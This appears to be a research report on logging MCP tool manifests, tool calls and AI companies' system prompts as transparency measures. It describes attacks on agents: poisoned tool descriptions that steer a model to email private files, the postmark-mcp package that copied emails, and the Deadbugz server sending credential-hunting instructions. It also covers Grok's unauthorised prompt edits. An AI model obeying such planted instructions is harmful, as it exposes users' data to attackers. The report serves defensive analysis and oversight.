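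2. The system puts the request in a canonical form and checks it against the company's rules. For example, the rules may allow an agent to read financial records but not change them.
3. If the request passes, a separate component signs its hash with a key that the model can't access.
4. A verifier checks the signature and adds the request to a log.
5. The tool runs. The system then gives auditors the log's root hash, a hash of the tool's output, and the time taken for verification and execution.

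The poisoned tide description might persuade a model to email private files to an attacker. If the rules allow that email, the system approves the request and logs it as an authorised call. The records that Jamshidi and colleagues describe identify the tool but don't include a hash of its description. From the log, an investigator could find the email but couldn't tell which version of the tide description the model had read.

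### How well did the call log work?

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models and batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic requests. They included requests with expired timestamps, invalid signatures or excessive permissions, as well as copies of old requests. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the invalid requests. Verification took no more than 9.4 milliseconds on small devices.

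These tests concerned altered or unauthorised requests, so they don't show whether the system would stop a valid request prompted by a poisoned description. The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each one contributed:

| Part switched off | Main effect | Result with the full system | Result without this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Invalid requests accepted | 0.8% | 18.7% |
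| Timestamp check | Replayed requests detected | 99.1% | 22.8% |
| Log | Completeness of the audit record | 99.5% | 42.3% |

Signatures and timestamp checks did much of the work of keeping bad requests out. The log mainly helped auditors reconstruct what had happened afterwards.

Only about 80% of signature verifications succeeded, whatever the batch size, so the system was less reliable at checking signatures than the rejection rates might suggest. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to delays in telling verifiers which signing keys had been revoked. In the largest batch, a single key produced more than 80% of the signatures, so its theft or revocation would have affected most of the system's work.

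The results are hard to judge because the paper leaves parts of the experimental setup blank. It still has placeholders such as "Specify actual value" where the number of test runs and the models' settings should be. It also doesn't make clear which signature scheme the researchers used or give their computers' specifications, so the timings are hard to compare with those of other systems.

Jamshidi and colleagues also describe the log inconsistently. They first calculate its root with a Merkle tree, but then update it by hashing the old root with the newest entry. The second method generally produces a hash chain and a different root. The short inclusion proofs they rely on work with the tree, not the chain.

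Jamshidi and colleagues exclude malicious verification servers, dishonest insiders and compromised auditors from their security analysis. Sending root hashes to outside auditors could expose a rewritten log, but the design has no witnesses or gossip to detect a split view. They estimate that misconduct would have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of escaping ten audits, assuming that each audit has an independent 90% chance of catching it. If the operator showed every auditor the same clean branch, all ten audits could miss the misconduct.

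### Recording which servers a host accepts

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes logging a host's decisions about which servers and tools to allow. Before connecting, the host fetches a clearance statement for the server from a fixed web address and verifies it. The host also keeps a list of the tools each server may offer.

The log records four kinds of decision. When the host accepts a server, the entry normally includes the server's clearance level and the key that signed the statement. When verification fails, the host refuses the connection or issues a warning, depending on how strictly it is configured, and records the reason. It also records any attempt to use a tool that isn't on the list. MCP servers can keep using the existing message format, because the host does the checking and logging.

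An auditor could use these records to find out when a company accepted the tide service and who authorized it. The records would not show that a tool's description had been rewritten if its name stayed on the approved list, because the entries don't include the description or its hash.

The design uses a hash chain to expose deleted or backdated entries and makes independent witnesses optional. If no witness or other outsider has kept an earlier hash, whoever controls the log could rewrite an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain undetected.

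### How the designs compare

| Design | What is logged | Who submits entries | Who runs the log | Who checks | Protection against split views | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail's log | Versions of tool manifests | Presumably the server's developers | Not specified | Gateways | Not specified | Idea |
| ANS, from Courtney and colleagues | Registrations and later status changes, with an optional metadata hash | A registrar | Any organisation, possibly the registrar | Clients at the Gold level, and monitors | Checkpoints on a ledger, for those who check it | Draft specifications, public code and a running service |
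| Call log from Jamshidi and colleagues | Approved tool calls | The verification software | Presumably the company using the agents | The company and outside auditors | No witnesses or gossip; auditors receive root hashes | Prototype tested on synthetic requests |
| *Attested Tool-Server Admission* | Decisions to allow, refuse or warn about servers, and blocked tools | The host | Presumably the host's operator | Auditors | Optional witnesses | Proposed extension to MCP |

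## Could AI companies' own instructions be logged?

The logs in the previous section record agents, tool calls and outside servers. None is meant for the AI company's own system prompt, which usually has more authority over the model than any tool description. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that the system prompt takes precedence over what users write, and that a company can change it instantly by editing the text, without retraining the model.

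On 14 May 2025, somebody at Elon Musk's company xAI edited the system prompt of the Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

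This was the second such incident that year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, records an earlier unauthorised prompt change, in February 2025, that led to political censorship.

*Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the May instruction as Grok reported it, but warns that the chatbot may have made it up. It also mentions a suggestion that somebody inserted the instruction through a separate tool, in which case publishing the system prompt would not have revealed it.

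### Did the published prompts match the real ones?

In at least one case, a company's published prompts did not include the wording later blamed for its chatbot's posts. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, at first suspected a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted that line from its public files on 9 July. But by 12 July Grok's official explanation had attributed the posts to different wording, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this wording was missing from the history of the published prompts.

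xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged the company to make the files update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would prevent accidental omissions, but xAI would still control what the program copied.

The files did let outsiders follow some of the fixes. On 12 July xAI added a new line that allowed politically incorrect answers. On 15 July it removed a line that permitted vulgarity, and told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

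In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had last updated its published prompt files in December 2025. xAI had made several edits in a single week the previous summer, so it more likely stopped publishing some of its edits than went seven months without making any, though the files alone can't confirm this.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and promised to record changes to them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). By July 2026, the institute had counted prompts for 13 models, some with several dated versions.

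These versions show how Anthropic changes a model's behaviour. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found a new section telling Claude to look for missing information with its tools before asking the user. That affects how readily an agent acts on its own. Without these versions, a user might have noticed only that Claude asked fewer questions.

The published record leaves out a lot:

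- **Other versions of the prompt.** Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company shares a single version of the core prompt for current models, which applies only to some conversations without web search. All other conversations, including any that use web search, rely on unpublished versions.
- **The API.** The published changes don't apply to developers who connect their own applications to Claude through its programming interface.
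- **Tool descriptions.** Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, found these only in a leaked copy, where the instructions for the search tool alone ran to 6,471 tokens. They were still missing from the published prompts in April 2026, when Willison asked Claude for them and got a list of 23 tools.

A public log of the published text would therefore record only part of what Claude reads. For example, a change to the search tool's instructions could take effect without appearing in the log.

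### What other companies publish, and what the EU requires

Companies that follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include their system prompts in a document called a Model Report. Following the Code is a way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1 also requires the report to describe how the company intends its model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse.

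The Model Report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The public gets at most a summary, and companies may remove commercially sensitive details from it. As of July 2026, the nine companies in the index from Future of Life Institute stood as follows:

| Company | Published system prompts for its main chat products | Position on the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, without tool descriptions | Signed |
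| xAI | Yes, last updated in December 2025 | Signed the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 7.1 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral | No | Signed |
| Meta | No | Declined to sign |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No | No public stance |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have agreed to give a regulator text that they don't show the public. But Measure 7.1 doesn't require a list of every edit, and a single copy soon goes out of date if a company changes its prompt as often as xAI did in July 2025. The regulator also has no built-in way to check that the copy matches the prompt in use.

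Companies are more open about coding agents, because much of the software runs on the user's computer. Willison found readable prompts in the source code of OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe. One Codex prompt includes an instruction not to mention goblins unless they are clearly relevant. xAI published the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the main prompt doesn't require secrecy, but the prompts for its sub-agents, which handle parts of a task, forbid them to reveal their instructions to users.

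### The case for publication

AI Futures Project argues that the system prompt is the easiest place for a company or a rogue employee to bias a model. Training a model to behave differently can take weeks or months and involves many people, while one person can edit a prompt in minutes. If the prompt is public, people can object to a bad edit. The project cites Google's image generator, which put Black and brown people into pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. It attributes this to a line in the prompt that asked for different ethnicities and told the model not to reveal the guideline. The project also worries about hidden advertising, such as a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's drug to a user who feels sad.

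The Future of Life Institute adds that outside experts need the prompts to verify companies' safety claims and replicate their results. For full transparency, it wants companies to publish the exact prompts they use, keep version histories, and explain how and why they made important decisions. None of the nine companies does all of this. Users seem to want more openness too, since the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts.

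A company could publish a harmless prompt and secretly use another. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on the law to deter this. It expects regulators, investors and journalists to punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, and it wants legal protection and rewards for employees who report the lie. A log would help those employees by preserving signed evidence of what the company had told the public, so investigators could compare it with the internal version.

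### Reasons for secrecy

Neumann and colleagues say companies have legitimate reasons to hide their prompts. Attackers who know the exact wording may find it easier to write text that overrides it, and users may find ways around the safety rules. Competitors could also copy a prompt that took a lot of work to develop.

Prompts often leak, which weakens the security argument for keeping them secret. Willison wrote in 2025 that "you can't stop a system prompt from leaking" and relied on a leaked copy to describe Claude's tools. If determined people can get the text, secrecy may hide it more reliably from ordinary users than from attackers.

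Some passages could still be too dangerous to publish. A list of secret bomb-making techniques that a model must never mention would help bomb-makers. AI Futures Project would let companies black out such a passage if they explained why. It suggests that outside experts could confirm that the hidden part contained nothing else of concern.

### How much does the prompt explain?

Even a complete and accurate prompt would not fully explain a model's behaviour. AI Futures Project concedes that a company patiently trying to manipulate opinion could train the bias into the model, which would be subtler than Grok's outbursts and would not appear in the prompt. It therefore also wants companies to publish their model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave.

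Grok shows the limits of logging prompts. In a post that Willison quotes, xAI explained two problems with Grok 4 in July 2025. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none as an AI, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI fixed both problems by changing the prompt, but neither explanation involves a bad instruction in it. The software developer Ian Bicking also doubted that a prompt edit alone could explain the antisemitic posts, because small edits don't push other companies' models into such behaviour.

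Prompts are still worth monitoring, because they can change within minutes and the effects can be large. But reviewers who find nothing wrong with a prompt have ruled out only one cause of bad behaviour.

### Why a GitHub page is not a transparency log

GitHub stores files with Git, which links saved versions, called commits, in a hash chain. If xAI reworded an old prompt, anyone who had kept a copy could notice.

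However, the owner of a repository can replace its entire history, and a newcomer sees only the replacement. Git also accepts any commit date the author enters. In April 2026, Willison openly used this feature to make Anthropic's prompts easier to compare, having an AI agent arrange them in a Git repository with fake commit dates that matched the dates of publication. A company could use the same feature to backdate a prompt it had forgotten to publish or had hidden.

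Git also doesn't require the signed checkpoints and consistency proofs of a transparency log. A saved copy can therefore show that a repository has changed, but the owner could deny the earlier version if that version wasn't signed. GitHub offers some protection against a split view, because xAI doesn't control GitHub's servers. Anthropic's web page has less protection, because the company can overwrite the text and could in principle show some visitors a different version. Public web archives may have old copies, but they don't necessarily capture every change.

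A log with witnesses would fix these weaknesses, and xAI could not later have secretly added the missing July instruction to an old version. But the log would not have revealed that the instruction was missing, because xAI would presumably have logged the same incomplete files that it copied to GitHub.

### What the model actually receives

An MCP host can check a tool description because it receives the text before the model does. A chatbot user can't check the system prompt this way. The company's server puts the prompt in front of the user's question and returns only the answer, so the user has no copy of the prompt to hash.

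Users can ask the model to repeat its prompt, as Willison did with a ChatGPT feature for students. Several attempts gave the same text, which suggests that it was genuine but doesn't prove it. Willison also relayed an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, had refused to reveal its prompt. The refusal may have been a display fault, and a fragment of prompt text in a later screenshot may have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Willison concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell for sure.

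Developers who write their own system prompts may not see all the instructions a model receives either. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying it. The model answered correctly, and did so again when he added a system prompt telling it to speak French. OpenAI was apparently inserting text of its own. Another developer extracted what looked like the hidden prompt, which also set how long the answers should be. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

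Even an honest company's published prompt may differ from the text the model reads. Claude's published prompt has a placeholder where the server inserts the current date. Grok's has conditional passages, such as one about web search that the server includes only when search is on. A hash of the published template would therefore not match a hash of the finished text. To compare the two, an auditor would need to know which values the server had filled in and which conditional passages it had included.

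### How Apple ties a log to running software

Apple has published a way to connect a log to what a server is running. Its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in June 2024, processes AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple designed it so that users would not simply have to trust the company's promises about privacy. It works roughly like this:

1. Apple prepares a new version of the server software and adds its measurements, which are hashes of the code, to a public append-only log.
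2. It publishes the software itself within 90 days, so that researchers can inspect it and check that it matches the log.
3. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software that it loads. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, signs a statement that links these measurements to the server's encryption key. This is a hardware attestation.
4. Before sending a request, the user's device verifies the attestation and checks that the measurements match a version in the log.
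5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

If Apple put unlogged software on a server, users' devices would not send it readable data. Chrome similarly rejects unlogged certificates, but Apple's attestation also provides evidence about the software running on a particular machine. Neither a software log nor a published prompt can provide that evidence.

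Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because a flaw in the Secure Enclave or a stolen key could make a false attestation look genuine. They also have to rely on researchers to read the code. A server can run a new version before Apple publishes it for inspection, so harmful code could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple had a chance to find it.

In its announcement, Apple describes the measurements as covering code, including the operating system, applications and other executable files, but does not say that they cover system prompts. If a prompt is part of the measured software, any edit changes the measurements and requires a new log entry. If the server loads the prompt from elsewhere, or receives it with each request, the prompt could change without changing the measurements.

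A setting outside a program's published code can change what the program does, as Grok Build shows. Before xAI released it as open source, researchers found that it was uploading users' entire code repositories, including files the model didn't need. xAI stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers. The upload code was still in the published version, and Huxiu reports that xAI could in theory turn it on again without users installing an update. A company could likewise change a prompt stored on its servers without changing the hash of the program that reads it.

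## Where does the comparison with web certificates break down?

Unlike a chatbot's user, an MCP host sees tool descriptions and instructions first and could refuse any that aren't logged, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. But manifests differ from certificates in ways that limit what a log could reveal, and no single company controls access to tools the way Google controls access to websites through Chrome.

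### Most remote tools are behind a login

Anyone who connects to a public website receives its certificate, so researchers can scan the web and compare the certificates they find with the logs. But strangers can't see the tools on many MCP servers. Sohail tried to reach 179 remote servers, 29 from the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts servers. The Smithery sample included 50 of the most used servers, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 with few users.

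| | Official registry | Smithery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers tried | 29 | 150 | 179 |
| Servers reached | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| Required a login | 10 | 53 | 63 |
| Showed their tools to anyone | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Failed after the first contact | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Sohail could therefore scan only seven servers for poisoned descriptions. All seven passed, but seven is too few to estimate how common poisoning is. Sohail had also planned to train a program to predict scan results from public information, but could not because there were no failures for it to learn from.

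Smithery's own gateway requires the login, which protects the servers but also keeps out anyone who wants to inspect their tools. Sohail's proposed log would let outsiders read the manifests anyway.

Outsiders reading the log could see only what the publisher had submitted. To check that the server sends the same text, somebody has to sign in, and a dishonest server could recognise a researcher's account and send it the submitted text while sending customers something else. Checking tools behind a login would therefore fall mainly to customers' hosts, whereas outsiders can do much of the checking for certificates.

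Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, but they are probably more recent. The official registry launched on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), Kraishan found no records in it from before that month, and Sohail cites a 2026 version of the scanning software. The paper is also a weak source on earlier research, because some of its references look like placeholders, including one to "A. Doe et al."

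The sample is also small. By August 2026, about 36% of the 72,606 version records in the official registry listed a remote address.

### One tool name can have many manifests

A tool server may have good reasons to show different customers different tools, whereas a website can have several valid certificates but has no need to tailor them to each visitor.

Until July 2026, a server could change its list of tools during a session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that offers a tool for connecting to a database, then adds two more once the agent has used it. A researcher who copied the list at the start of the session would have missed the two added tools.

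The July revision ended this by removing sessions from the protocol. Alexander's reason was that large agents often start smaller ones to handle parts of a task, and each had to fetch every server's list again in case it had changed. With ten small agents and five servers, that meant 50 requests when five would have been enough. The change would also help a log, because two requests with the same credentials should now get the same list unless the server has been updated.

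Lists can still vary with the caller's credentials. If the tide service offers ten tools and grants access to each one separately, there are 1,024 possible lists but only ten manifests. Hashing each tool separately, as mcpseal does, would avoid most of the problem.

It would also avoid a problem with long lists, which servers send in pages. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), nothing guarantees that the pages are consistent with each other. A host that fetches them during an update may get duplicate or missing entries, so a hash of the whole list might match neither the old version nor the new one.

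Hashing tools separately doesn't help if the same tool has different descriptions for different customers. The Model Context Protocol doesn't require a tool's description to be the same for everyone. A publisher with 500 customers could log 500 versions of `tide_times`. The host could confirm that its own version was in the log, but a monitor would have to work out whether an odd version was one the customer had requested or an attack on that customer.

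Servers must label each tool list "public" or "private" in a field named `cacheScope`. A public list contains nothing specific to a user, so a shared gateway may store one copy and give it to everybody. A private list may be reused only for the same credentials. If two customers received different versions of a public list at the same time, and neither copy was out of date, they would have reason to be suspicious. But the server chooses the label, so a dishonest server could mark its list private to excuse any difference.

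### The harm may be outside the manifest

A certificate contains the whole statement that a browser relies on, but a manifest only describes a program, and that program can change while the manifest stays the same.

This seems to have happened with `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly sent a copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's developer.

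Koi writes that nothing else changed in that version. It doesn't discuss the tool description separately, but the added line was in the code that sends the email, so the description was almost certainly unchanged. A host that compared manifests would have found no difference, and a log of manifests would have recorded nothing new.

Koi calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The scale is uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. The Hacker News (2025) puts total downloads at 1,643 and says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025. The news broke that same month, which contradicts Koi's suggestion that users had relied on the package for months.

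Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. If it had been watching a log that included the package, it might also have noticed that somebody was using its name, much as Google noticed Symantec's test certificate. But anyone could have claimed the name on npm, so the entry alone would not have shown that anything was wrong.

A tool's results can also change without a new version. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent tools the same requests and compared the answers.

 

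*ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose answers drifted over 77 days, while a check of version numbers showed no change. Drift doesn't necessarily indicate an attack, since one of the tools reported current conditions, which ought to change. In a simulated rug pull, checking tools by their behaviour cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

The model also reads what a tool sends back. If an agent asks for the tide at Dover, the answer might contain the time of high water followed by a hidden instruction. The Model Context Protocol allows results to include text, whole documents and links to further documents. It also recommends passing error messages, which the server writes, to the model so that the model can correct its mistakes. A publisher can't log any of this in advance, because the server produces it for each call. A manifest log also wouldn't cover a remote document that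 the manifest only refers to.

Pillar Security describes an attack campaign, Deadbugz, in which an MCP server behaves normally for three tool calls, then starts sending instructions to look for credentials. Some of these arrive through prompts, which are reusable templates that a server can offer separately from its tools. A reviewer who connected and read the tool list could easily have missed them. To catch this, a log would have to cover prompts as well as manifests, and hosts would have to check the text each time they received it.

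### Which changes are bad?

A website's owner can usually recognise an unauthorised certificate, and a tool's publisher can usually recognise an unauthorised edit to the tool's description or instructions. But if the publisher is the attacker, somebody has to judge whether the text itself is malicious.

The amount of reading this would take depends on how often descriptions change. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. Only 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days. Three-quarters never changed any part of their entry, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

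Bharti observed blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that models read. Those descriptions may change more often, judging by the package releases that Ameur and colleagues compared.

A monitor can't save much work by watching only the servers that change most. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and rechecked the top 5%, but this caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next and couldn't cover servers that joined later. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with regular sweeps of the whole registry. That came to about 39 descriptions a day in the final month, which a small team could read.

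Bharti points out that a new hash shows that something changed, but not whether the change was a repair, a rebranding or an attempt to avoid detection. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious security weakness, but thinks both probably reflect careless maintenance. Most of those weaknesses were servers left open to the network, not poisoned descriptions.

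*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by their behaviour, or about one in 630. This rough figure is a minimum, and it counts skills rather than changes to them. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) reconstructs the histories of skills on GitHub and notes that earlier research mostly treated skills as if they never changed.

None of these studies measures what share of changes is malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that it were also one in 630. At 39 changes a day, there would be one malicious change about every 16 days. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the honest changes, it would raise about six false alarms for each malicious one.

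Automated scanners also miss attacks. According to *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, Trail of Bits got past all the scanners protecting public skill marketplaces in under an hour. Unlike certificate monitors, scanners that use language models, as Bharti's does, might also be misled by a description written to mislead an agent.

### What would publication reveal?

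A logged manifest would reveal more than the server names in a certificate. The manifest for a bank's account-freezing tool, for example, might show which details staff must enter and when they may override a refusal.

When certificate authorities raised a similar objection, Chrome refused to accept partly hidden names and pointed companies to private certificate authorities instead. Tools could follow the same pattern. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry is only for publicly available servers, and companies with strict privacy requirements are expected to run their own registries. A host could exempt servers in those private registries from public logging, as Go's build tool does for private modules.

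Commercial servers behind a login are a harder case. Their publishers may not want competitors to read the descriptions, although any customer already can. Publishers could log only a hash, as SCITT allows. Customers could then confirm that they had all received a logged version, and a customer who found a poisoned description could prove that its hash was in the log. But outsiders couldn't read the text, and Sohail proposed a log so that they could.

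The registry's maintainers can remove spam, malicious code and impersonators from public view, but a log entry is permanent. This matters more for free text than for certificates, because developers sometimes publish secrets by mistake. Kraishan found a few passwords or keys, apparently still in use, in the public code of MCP servers. If one of these ended up in a logged description, the developer could replace it but not remove the old one from the log.

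### Who could require logging?

The closest equivalent to Chrome's logging rule would be a host that refused unlogged manifests. Hosts can already restrict which tools an agent uses. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can be limited to the servers in a chosen registry, according to the notes page *Model Context Protocol Registry*. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, cites as a good example another GitHub system, whose gateway keeps a list of the tools each agent may see. A host could add a log check to such a list, but the lists alone don't make changes public.

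No host has as much power over publishers as Chrome does, though. Tool publishers deal with many hosts, which have differed even in basic behavior. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session until the user closed the program. If only one host required logging, a publisher might choose not to support that host.

The Model Context Protocol could impose a common rule, but of the more than 40 proposals in its published index, none mentions a transparency log in its title. A new rule would also leave out older servers for a while. When the July revision removed sessions, servers that still needed them could stay on the previous version, and hosts that supported both versions could keep using those servers. Chrome's rule for new certificates eventually covered almost all certificates because the old ones expired. Manifests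 have no expiry date, so hosts would have to stop accepting the old protocol version to bring the remaining servers under the rule.

The official registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so a monitor would know whom to alert. But it is otherwise far from being a log. It doesn't store tool manifests, and MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) warns that its data may be reset during the preview period. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep every version of a server's tool definitions, show clients what changed, and require new consent when a server moves to a different host. This would make many silent changes visible, though users would still have to trust the registry not to rewrite its records.

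For skills, OWASP goes further and advises registries to record every publication, update and deletion in a transparency log similar to Certificate Transparency, but it can't enforce this. Its sample code also leaves out the main safeguard, because it doesn't request an inclusion proof or verify a checkpoint. The code only fetches a skill's entries from the log's server and checks whether the expected hash is among them, so a dishonest operator could send back whatever hash would pass the check.

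Hosting companies could do much of the logging, whoever made the rule. Smithery's gateway put a login in front of almost all the Smithery servers that Sohail reached, so each developer didn't have to set one up. The same gateway could submit manifests to a log, as certificate authorities and Cloudflare submitted certificates for website owners. Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached, although this figure is inflated because most of the sample came from Smithery. None of the 20 servers reached through the official registry used Smithery's hosting, so their publishers would have to log the manifests themselves or find another company to do it.
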